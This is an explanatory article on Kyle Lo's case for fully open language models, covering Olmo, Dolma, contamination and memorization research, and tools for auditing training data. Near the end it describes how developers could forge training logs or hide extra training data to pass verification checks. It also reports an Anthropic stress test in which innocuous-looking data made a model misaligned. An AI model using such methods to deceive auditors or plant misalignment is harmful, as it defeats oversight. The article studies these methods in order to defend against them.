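# Kyle Lo's case for fully open language models

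## Who is Kyle Lo, and what does he mean by a "fully open" model?

Kyle Lo is a computer scientist who works on the text that language models learn from. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. Lo spent several years at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. He co-led data research there for Olmo, the institute's series of language models, and later co-led the whole project, before moving to Microsoft in 2026 (GeekWire, *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*). In talks and interviews, he has argued that researchers can study a language model properly only if its developer publishes the training data along with the model. He calls models released this way "fully open".

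### From research papers to training data

Lo's early work was on collections of scientific papers. A speaker biography from that period, NISO's *Kyle Lo*, describes him as a member of the Ai2 team behind Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research literature, and co-creator of two open datasets, S2ORC and CORD-19. S2ORC is a large collection of academic papers in a form that software can process. In early 2020, Ai2 built CORD-19, a similar collection of research on the new coronavirus, with the US National Institutes of Health and other groups at the direction of the White House. Outside teams used it to make search and analysis tools.

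The move to language models came in early 2023. Lo and three colleagues told the story on Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast by Nathan Lambert, who was also working on Olmo at the time. The archive page, Interconnects' *Interviews*, dates the episode to January 22, 2025. The episode is the longest record of Lo talking about openness, but its transcript needs some care because software produced it, and Lambert warns on the page that the software is poor at telling the speakers apart.

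By that account, Olmo began as a side project with no budget of its own. Lo recalled that nobody had published a pretraining corpus the team could use, a problem he later lectured on. They tried to reconstruct the data from what Google DeepMind had written about its Gopher model and Meta about its first Llama. Luca Soldaini, who led the data work with Lo, remembered gathering the sources in March and April 2023 and handing over the finished collection around the end of June. Ai2 later published that collection as Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

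### How a language model is made

Developers first assemble a training corpus from large crawls of the web and other sources, such as computer code, books and academic papers. They then remove duplicates, junk and unsafe material, so a list of sources shows only part of what the model was trained on. Lo pointed out on Interconnects that the filters for safety, quality and duplication affect one another, and that teams can experiment even with the order in which they apply them.

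Pretraining comes next, and it is the longest stage. The model guesses the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. This happens over the whole corpus. Along the way, the developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a family of five small models. Ai2 pretrained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size. It then trained them on 100 billion curated tokens, in a stage that developers call mid-training, and on another 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints from these three stages.

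A pretrained model can continue a text but is not much use for answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to make good answers more likely. For Olmo 3.1 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 processors.

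When asked what post-training does, Lo answered "elicitation", meaning that it draws out abilities the model already learned in pretraining. If he is right, a developer who publishes only the post-training data has left out most of what would explain the model.

### Degrees of openness

Each stage produces something that a developer can publish or keep private: the corpus and the code that filtered it, the checkpoints, the post-training examples, and the finished weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes release as a spectrum, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse. One step on the spectrum covers models released with their data and code but under a licence that limits use, such as BLOOM, a 2022 model from the BigScience research project. The table below ranks models by how much of their training data is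 public, since that is what Lo cares about.

| Degree of openness | What an outsider can get | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface only | Answers to queries | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | The finished weights, to run and adapt | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) |
| Open weights with part of the data | The weights, some training datasets, training recipes | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (Nvidia) |
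| Fully open | Weights, training data, code, checkpoints, documentation | Olmicro 2.7B (Ai2) |

Most models that people call open belong in the second row. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news feed.

Nvidia's place in the table is the least certain. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, presents the Nemotron family as models, datasets and recipes together, and a copy of the Bolt model on Hugging Face, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, is tagged with Nvidia datasets from both pretraining and post-training. It is unclear how much of the full corpus those datasets make up. (NVIDIA announced on December 1 that the next generation, Nemotron 4, is due in early 2027.) A release can also include extensive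 data for only one stage of training. For two models specialised in olympiad mathematics, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists the worked examples and reinforcement learning problems among its published files, but these cover only the extra training. The general-purpose Nemotron model underneath had already learned from a far larger corpus.

The boundary of the bottom row, for fully open models, is also imprecise. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of models, states that every training dataset is public and identifies the version used, but readers must download some third-party data from its original providers. They can do so only as long as the providers keep the files online.

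### Lo's definition, from 2024 to 2026

Readers have to infer what Lo means by "fully open" from short texts, mostly talk abstracts. None of them formally defines the term, but the later ones are more exact.

The earliest is a joint statement from December 2024, when Lo and Ai2 colleagues taught a tutorial on building language models at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The tutorial's abstract, *Opening the Language Model Pipeline*, calls for "powerful, truly open LMs". According to the abstract, the strongest models sat behind proprietary interfaces, and their makers disclosed little about data, architecture or development, details that scientists need to study the models' biases and risks.

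In 2025 Lo extended his complaint to models already called open. In *The OLMo Cookbook*, an invited talk at a workshop of the ICLR conference, he observed that even open models often come without their training data or the recipes to reproduce them. He argued that this hampers research on how data shapes what a model can do and where it fails. He described Olmo as a project to develop and share "fully open language models". A seminar of the same title at MIT CSAIL has the same abstract, so the two count as one statement.

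When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, Lo posted a thread highlighting the data for every stage of training. He gave his clearest account of "fully open" in February 2026, in the abstract for his *Olmo 3* talk at the University of Texas at Austin. There he compares Olmo 3 with "weights-only models" and says it performs about as well as the best of them at its size, but also comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which "enable research interventions beyond final weights".

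An intervention here means going back into the training run. Lo had described one that he found exciting on Interconnects a year earlier. A researcher takes two checkpoints and the data the model saw between them, changes some of that data, repeats that part of the training, and measures how much the new model differs from the old one. The same change might have quite different effects early and late in pretraining. This experiment requires the training data as well as the checkpoints, unless the researcher can afford to pretrain from the beginning, in which case the data may be enough. This is why Lo's list has several items. In the same interview, he said he wanted more projects that require a "fully open constellation of artifacts".

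### Documentation as a condition

Lo also wants open releases to be finished and documented, a requirement that the abstracts leave out. In July 2024 Ai2 released an update to the first Olmo with its weights and checkpoints, but without a blog post or proper documentation. Lo said on Interconnects that it had probably been one of the harder models to do research with, and that the team had usually steered people who asked towards the April version. He said that people spend time on half-finished releases and end up frustrated, and that he wanted to be fully open without adding "noise".

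The speaker labels are poor, but that matters less for this point because the others in the room agreed. Soldaini said the team could open up its file storage, but the contents would be useless to outsiders because only the person who ran an experiment can explain it. Dirk Groeneveld, who led pretraining, would have liked to publish the failed runs too, but said more urgent work always took priority over describing them.

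A lab that publishes only what it can explain will leave things out. In January 2025, for example, Ai2 had still not released the failed training run of a model with 70 billion weights, though the team said it had learned a great deal from the run. In Lo's usage, then, a model is fully open if everything that went into *that model* is available and understandable, even if the lab has not released all of its research.

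### Ai2's version

Ai2 had used a similar definition before any of these talks. In a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023, Ali Farhadi, its chief executive at the time, said that Ai2 considers a model open "when it is released in full", and he listed training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. Lo's list is nearly the same, with intermediate checkpoints as the main addition. Later Ai2 definitions are looser. The *OLMo 2 32B* announcement asks for "all data, code, weights, and details", while the *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025 names data, code and weights, and counts Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus as fully open on that basis. The *Olmo 3* announcement also goes further than any of these definitions by arguing for opening the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency that someone would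 need to make or modify the model.

Farhadi's standard required completeness but allowed restrictions on use. At the time, Ai2 was releasing models and datasets, where it could, under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses. It first released Dolma under that licence and later switched the dataset to a permissive one. The change mattered a good deal in an argument going on elsewhere.

### Does "open" require the data itself?

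The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, published a definition for AI on October 28, 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), a developer must release the weights and the complete source code, but not the training data. Instead of the data, the developer must provide information detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

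The organisation's commentary is stricter than that summary. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says that developers must share any data that is legal to copy and share. If data is for sale, or is public but not theirs to redistribute, they must say exactly where to get it. Only data that nobody may share, such as patient records, can stay private, and developers must describe it closely enough that a hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients. A company that withholds shareable data to protect a commercial lead would fail to meet the definition.

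Its main reason for the exception is that legal rights over data vary between countries and change over time. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about an earlier draft, gives the example of the Pile, the corpus used to train the very open Pythia models. Its hosts took it down after a copyright complaint, although sharing it appears to be lawful in Japan. If sharing the data were compulsory, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile was taken down. The post adds that Dolma seems to carry the same legal uncertainty. The organisation also feared that a strict rule would confine open source AI to the small field in which all data is free to share, while proprietary developers trained on whatever they liked.

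Critics made their case in 2024 on the organisation's forum, in a thread called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Julia Ferraioli argued in the opening post that data is to an AI system what source code is to a program, and proposed that developers release equivalent synthetic data where the real data is legally risky. Others in the thread doubted that anyone could rebuild an equivalent system from a description, or test whether they had. Stefano Maffulli, then the organisation's executive director, replied that nobody rebuilds Olmo or Pythia from scratch just to check them, that people adapt the finished weights instead, and that retraining would not produce an identical model anyway. One critic answered that a retrained model should still match the original statistically, and that wide adoption depends on people being able to try retraining it.

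Maffulli's reply works well for how people modify models, but less well for how they study them. A hospital may have an excellent reason to withhold its records, but that reason doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model learned from them. The Open Source Initiative more or less grants this, saying in its commentary that training data is important for studying AI systems and that openly shareable data is the best way to enable such study. Lo's argument is almost entirely about study. None of his abstracts mentions the Initiative, and he could accept its definition as a sensible rule for who may use the words "open source" without giving up anything he has said.

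Olmo was among the handful of models that passed when volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition. One participant in the thread argued that it should fail because of Dolma's restrictive licence, until another pointed out that Ai2 had changed the licence. The Initiative's definition and Lo's list give different results for a model whose developer has released everything the law permits and described the rest. The Initiative would call that model open source, but it would not be fully open by Lo's list.

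## Why does Lo say researchers need the training data, and what have they found with it?

A language model gets nearly all its abilities and most of its faults from its training corpus. When a model solves a hard mathematics problem, it may have learned the method, or it may have seen the problem and its solution on a web page during training. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to search the corpus for the problem. Even if they find it, the model might have solved the problem without having seen it. To show that the page made the difference, they have to change the data, train again and compare the two models.

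Lo gave the steps of this argument for open data in different places. The first part is in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper he wrote with more than thirty others to introduce the dataset. *Dolma* calls open pretraining data "necessary to analyze how its composition influences model behavior", and gives memorization and contamination as examples of research that depends on it. It adds that models tend to do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data, so people who build on a model can make better decisions if they know what went into it. Lo himself gave the last step, training again from a checkpoint with altered data, on Interconnects.

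Lo's view that post-training is "elicitation" would strengthen the case for making pretraining data public. As evidence, the speakers discussed a Google paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. As they remembered it, removing one type of data from pretraining left a gap that later training could not fill. (The transcript credits this remark to Lambert, but the show notes suggest that Lo made it.) Lambert was less sure, because some post-training datasets hold 15 million mathematics examples, and a model might well learn new mathematics from that many. Lo did not himself argue from elicitation to public pretraining data, but the inference is fairly natural.

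### What Dolma contains

Ai2 built Dolma so that outsiders could do this kind of research. About four fifths of it is web text.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 2,479 | 81% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 411 | 13% |
| Social media (Reddit) | 89 | 3% |
| Academic papers (Semantic Scholar) | 70 | 2% |
| Public-domain books (Project Gutenberg) | 6 | 0.2% |
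| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 | 0.1% |

The team started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and ended with 11 terabytes. It kept only the English web pages, which cut the volume of web text by 61.7%, and then removed duplicate URLs and identical documents. It then applied rules to remove junk, such as paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, and used classifiers to detect hateful and sexual content. The team also masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

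When earlier work gave no clear answer, the team ran what it called data ablations. It trained small models, with 1.2 billion weights, on datasets that differed in one decision. Each model trained on at most 150 billion tokens, and the team compared the results on eight tests. Reddit comments were more useful as separate documents than as whole threads. A strict filter for toxic content that removed around a third of the text gave better scores than a lenient one that removed about 6%, but the team used the lenient filter because the strict one would have left too little text.

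Soldaini and colleagues followed known recipes where they could, so that findings from Dolma would also apply to models with secret data. But they left out Books3, a collection of books used to train Meta's first Llama, because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits, and they concede that many models learn from text that nobody may redistribute. Findings from Dolma are therefore firm evidence about Olmo but weaker evidence about other developers' models.

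### Replaying part of a training run

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, has tried something close to Lo's replay experiment. According to Ai2, Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues took Olmo checkpoints from early, middle and late pretraining and restarted the training with new facts mixed into the data. They tracked how the model picked up each fact and later forgot it. Seo said they used most of the checkpoints, "especially the early ones", and downloaded Dolma to add their own material to it.

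This study did need a fully open model. With checkpoints but no corpus, the restarted run would have differed from the original in all of its training data, not just the inserted facts.

### Contamination

Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many of these questions are on the web, so they easily end up in a training corpus. Researchers usually look for them by searching for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that appear in both the benchmark and the corpus.

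A question of 40 tokens contains 33 overlapping runs of eight tokens. The first run covers tokens 1 to 8, the second covers 2 to 9, and the last covers 33 to 40. If 20 consecutive runs, or 61% of the total, occur together in one document in the corpus, that document contains an unbroken 27-token stretch of the question and is probably a copy. If the 20 matching runs are scattered over 20 unrelated pages, they may be stock phrases that many questions share. A sensible rule is therefore based on both the number of matches and where they occur, and it needs a cut-off.

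Lo's team described such a rule in its December 2025 technical report on Olmo 3. Its software, decon, samples runs of tokens from each training document at regular intervals. When a run matches a benchmark, decon checks the text on both sides and counts the neighbouring matches. If the count passes a threshold, which the team tuned by reading examples, decon removes the document. The team applied this to mid-training and the long-document stage, but not to the main pretraining corpus, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Decon's default run length for questions is five tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers another open source family, raised it to eight so that a match would need a longer overlap.

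To measure the effect, Lo's team ran all of mid-training, 100 billion tokens, once with the contaminated documents and once without. Removing them lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. But the clean-up also removed more than 60,000 DROP examples intended for training, so the model may have lost some legitimate practice as well as leaked answers. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data, yet the model did better on it after the leaked copies were removed, apparently because they were in a different format from the test. Finding a leak in the corpus therefore doesn't show that it raised the score.

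To get a cleaner measurement, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained their own models on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million weights. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies they reached the maximum.

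The researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and the gains disappeared. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, however many copies were in its training data. They conclude that the models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics from it. Their conclusion is convincing for these models, but the uncontaminated ones could solve almost nothing either. A model that can already do some mathematics might learn more from a leaked test.

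Rewording also defeats n-gram matching. In the 40-token example, changing every eighth token, five in all, leaves no run of eight intact. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for what these filters miss. They sampled 1% of the pretraining data, took all of the post-training data they studied, and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then had a language model judge whether the passages closest in meaning to each test question posed the same task.

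They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Olmo 3's own decontamination procedure caught 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. Their definition of a duplicate is broad, since it includes any passage that poses a more general task with the same solution. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a large collection of code very likely contains several. They also found that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since fixed this.

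The team also tested whether rewordings raise scores. They made new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that had no duplicates in the data they searched. They then mixed these into a training set of 10,000 examples, at a rate based on what they had found for MBPP. After training on this set, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR than a model trained on clean data, partly because the clean model got worse during training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. But two of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pretraining data is secret, showed gains of about the same size.

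This study needed open data only to count the duplicates, which nobody could have done without Olmo 3's corpus. The training experiment worked on Qwen because the clean and contaminated versions started from the same weights, so whatever Qwen had seen before affected both equally. Schaeffer and colleagues needed no existing model, only web text that they could control.

Some developers now look for reworded benchmark questions themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to check suspicious pairs of training samples and benchmark questions. The filter removed 20,671 post-training samples, about 0.09% of the total, that matched questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks.

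### Memorization

Models can recite some passages of their training corpus. A researcher with an open corpus can count how often each passage occurs, and will probably find that the model recites the frequent ones best. But passages that people copy hundreds of times are often famous or simple, and the model might have learned them easily anyway. Counting can therefore show that repetition is associated with memorization, but not whether repetition causes it.

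Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing the number of copies at random. They trained eight main models, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count had a standard version and a "perturbed" version, which was trained on the same text with passages inserted from books, biographies, chat dialogues and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these levels for smaller datasets.

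Because the researchers assigned passages to groups at random, famous and simple passages should be about equally common in each group. If the model reproduces the 256-copy passages better than the others, the extra copies are the cause. Its performance on passages with no copies shows how well it can do by guessing. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that already contained the chosen passages, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce the models' general abilities.

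Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorizes a password better if it appears once in 100 billion tokens than if it appears once in 500 billion. In six more models, they inserted the passages during only part of the training, and found that a model can forget an early passage if it doesn't appear again. They therefore advise developers to use a larger corpus and to place sensitive material early in training.

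The project needed an open corpus, a filtered web collection called DCLM, but not an existing fully open model. It produced several new fully open models, which Wei and colleagues published with their data, code and checkpoints. Anyone can now test a new method for detecting or erasing memorized text against a known list of what these models were trained on.

### Demographic bias in medical text

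In July 2026 Ai2 published *Who gets to understand AI?*, a post listing research that outsiders had done with Olmo. The list includes work at Northeastern University on demographic bias in clinical applications, and Ai2 says that "a fully open model was essential" in every case listed. Ai2 doesn't name the Northeastern paper, but the description fits *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

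Researchers asked an early Olmo model to write 1,000 short descriptions of patients for each of several diseases. In the descriptions for multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% were women and 69% were Black, compared with real figures of 64% and about 38%.

The researchers then looked inside the model for the source of these assumptions. They used activation patching, which copies the numbers a model computes while processing one text into its processing of another. They recorded the model's activity on the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the name of the disease in the request for a description. When they did this at one middle layer and at least doubled the signal's strength, the model described every patient as a man, and the rest of the description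 stayed much the same. Race was harder to change, which suggests that the model stores it less neatly.

The researchers used the same technique to test for bias in a medical judgement. They took hospital notes for 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "Female" patched in than with "Male", and 8.25 points more often with "Black" than with "White". The race figure is uncertain, because it varied by 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question and fell to 4.3 when the researchers stated the patient's race instead of patching it in. They also studied only one model and treated gender as binary.

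This study didn't use Olmo's training data. Ahsan and colleagues chose Olmo because they needed access to a model's internals, which any open-weight model provides. Ahsan's later work on race, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), used Google's Gemma 2, an open-weight model, partly because other researchers had already built tools for examining it. So Ai2's word "essential" is wrong here, if this is the study Ai2 meant. With the open data, the researchers could also have counted how often Dolma mentions women or Black patients alongside each disease, and checked whether the model's associations were stronger than those in the data or matched them.

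### Are open weights or small models enough?

These results give some support to the strongest objection to Lo's case, that researchers can learn most of what they want from open weights or from small models they train for the purpose. Researchers needed only open weights to find the bias in Olmo and to show that rewordings raise Qwen's scores. Purpose-built models gave the clearest evidence of cause, because their makers could randomize the training data or control how much of a particular kind they included.

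Open weights are less useful for finding out what a model was trained on. Researchers can probe a finished model for traces of a benchmark, and Nvidia did this alongside filtering its data. But Spiesberger and colleagues point out that memorization tests usually depend on matching strings, so the tests are unlikely to detect reworded benchmark questions. These researchers prefer to search the training data when they can. Without access to Olmo 3's training data, nobody outside Ai2 could probably have established that it contained half of ZebraLogic.

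Results from small models also may not hold at full size. Soldaini and colleagues list this among Dolma's limitations, since they made their choices with models of about 1 billion weights and many language models have between 7 billion and 70 billion. Short training runs can be misleading too. Groeneveld recalled on Interconnects that the first Olmo used a method of setting the initial weights that looked clearly better in trials of 100 or 200 billion tokens. In a model of 7 billion weights, problems with the method only began to show at around two trillion tokens.

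## Can open training data hold AI developers to account?

Lo's case for open data is mainly about research. But regulators, customers and people whose writing ends up in a training corpus want to use the data to check a company's claims about its model, and to have grounds for complaint if those claims are false.

### What Lo has said

Lo has said little in public about accountability. In January 2026 he posted about discussing fully open AI with Patty Murray, a US senator from Washington. In the abstract for his Texas talk a month later, he promised "full transparency across every development stage", but the benefit he named was to research.

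*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a guide for smaller AI developers, is two years older and contains the clearest statement with Lo's name on it. It says that releasing all of a model's datasets "can facilitate external scrutiny and support further research". It adds that developers can't always release data exactly as they used it, because other people may have privacy or property rights in it. Lo was one of 23 authors, so he endorsed this view but may not have written it.

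Ai2 has made the accountability argument more forcefully than Lo has. In a July 2026 post on who gets to understand AI, it wrote that researchers need the data and the training process to assess claims about safety, and shouldn't have to rely on a developer's assurances. The post doesn't mention Lo.

Open training data could help hold AI developers to account in three ways. Outsiders can use it to audit the developer that published it. They can also use it to build tests, then apply them to closed models. And they can point to it when other companies tell lawmakers that disclosure is impossible.

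### Auditing the open developer

Audits of open developers already work to some extent. For example, Ai2 fixed Olmo 3's data after outsiders found the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles. Ai2's July post also lists a study of "knowledge cutoffs", the dates after which a model supposedly has no information. The researchers checked whether the stated dates matched the information models actually rely on.

An audit can come after developers have already trained models on the data, though. Longpre and colleagues note that many developers trained models on LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions, without knowing that it contained sexual abuse material. Outsiders could later find the material because the dataset was public.

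Few people can search trillions of tokens for themselves. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that shows people using an Olmo model which phrases in its answer also occur in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps. (Lo is not among the authors.)

1. The software finds runs of words in the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest version of each match and doesn't let a match continue past the end of a sentence.
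2. It drops the commonplace matches. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens, and it keeps the matches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges matches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer as a whole, and highlights the matching phrases.

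The first step would take far too long if the software had to read the whole corpus each time, so Ai2 built an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the software finds where the phrase would fall in that order. If the full phrase isn't there, one of the two neighbouring entries contains the longest match for the start of the phrase, so the software needs only one search for each starting point in the answer.

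For the largest Olmo 2 model, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to post-training. Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations, and it took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens.

### Why a match is not a cause

In one example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the phrase in the training data, and the user could open the original web page. But Olmo could have learned the fact from many other pages, and only retraining without this one could show whether it mattered. Mathematical methods can estimate a document's influence without retraining, but they require too much computation at this scale.

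Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior research director at Ai2, similarly told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". Farhadi overstated what the tool can do when he said at the same briefing that it turned "a black box to a glass box".

The absence of a match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Renaming variables, like rewording benchmark questions, breaks up the exact matches, and the short pieces that remain occur in many documents.

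Judgements pose a similar difficulty. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine Olmo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so it would contain a small share of the matches anyway. Even so, someone who wanted to know why the model had judged a case unfairly would learn little from matching phrases.

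### Testing closed models

The most obvious objection is that the developers people worry about most publish no training data. An audit of Olmo gives the public no direct information about Claude or Gemini, which far more people use.

Supporters can reply that open models help researchers develop tests for closed ones. Longpre and colleagues describe a test that uses "canary strings". The makers of a benchmark add a unique sequence of characters to their files, and if a model later assigns that sequence an unusually high probability, its developer probably trained it on the files. Researchers use other methods to look for similar traces of ordinary text. To measure how often such a test is wrong, they need models whose training data they know, such as fully open ones. But many tests also require the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and a company can withhold those too.

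Open training data is less convincing as evidence about another developer's model. Anthropic had studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to a complex process inside the model. Ai2 researchers then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in Olmo's training data. GeekWire reported this as a sign that a model might have repeated an answer it had seen, since many developers train on similar text. That is possible, but Anthropic had examined Claude's computation, which is better evidence about Claude than the contents of Olmo's training data.

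### Is the published corpus the real one?

A company could publish a clean corpus and train on something else. Ai2 has little reason to do this, but a company required by law to disclose its data might. Comparing the corpus with the finished model would not prove which data the company used, because the weights contain no list of the training data.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that developers hand over a "training transcript" containing the data in the order of use, the code and the checkpoints. A checker retrains the model from one checkpoint on the data supposedly used between it and the next, then compares the result with that next checkpoint. Small differences between computers mean that the two models never match exactly, so the checker divides the distance between them by the average distance each moved from the starting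 checkpoint. If the two models are 2 units apart and each moved about 100 units, the error is 2%, and the developer's account of that segment is plausible.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the checker can repeat only a few segments. Choi and colleagues add a test for the rest that needs less computing. They found that a model predicts passages it has just trained on better than similar text it has not seen. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. They saw it in their own runs of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and in the open Pythia models, where it was clearer in the larger model. Researchers developed this test partly on open models and could use it on closed ones.

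The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer secretly skipped. The checker measures how much the model improved on a set of unseen passages and finds the level of improvement that 10% of them fall below. Passages the developer skipped should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If only 1% of all the claimed passages do, the developer could have skipped at most about 10% of the claimed passages (1% divided by 10%).

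The use of extra data is harder to rule out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to supply training data, raises the possibility that a developer trains on a private collection first and on the approved data afterwards. The training record from the first checkpoint onward would then look legitimate. Choi and colleagues would make developers commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer that publishes its files only after training can't prove that it fixed those numbers beforehand.

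*SciCheck* (2026), a newer proposal for checking training runs, cites work showing that cheats could also forge logs to pass an earlier version of the retraining check, using less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues designed their tests to catch the forgeries known in 2023, and the tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. But they don't prove that the method is secure, and they accept that it will almost certainly miss a change to just a few items.

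Checkpoints and data order can therefore expose a largely false corpus, but they are much less likely to expose a small omission, which may be what a dishonest developer wants to hide.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

Inspectors may miss harmful training data even when they have the complete corpus. In research at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways. They produced the data deliberately, as a stress test on a small research model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary corpora contain anything similar.

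Publishing training data in which nobody finds a problem may not show that a developer's model is safe. Open data still helps after someone notices bad behaviour, because researchers can remove a suspect part of the corpus and train again. But they need some idea of where to look and enough computing power to repeat the training.

### Public summaries under EU law

Lawmakers can require developers to disclose information about their training data without publishing all of it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it.

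In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find in March. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. They found none from the leading developers, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had not complied.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open source teams can write these summaries, rich companies can too. This is the best evidence that open releases strengthen the case for disclosure laws, and it counters any claim that the work is too difficult. It doesn't address companies' commercial objections, because a team that already publishes its data reveals nothing more by summarising it.

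On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, described supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects them to have their documents ready. It remains unclear whether the largest companies have published adequate summaries since March.

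A publisher might learn from a good summary that a developer had used its website, and a privacy regulator might spot a worrying source, but neither could use the summary to search for a particular passage.

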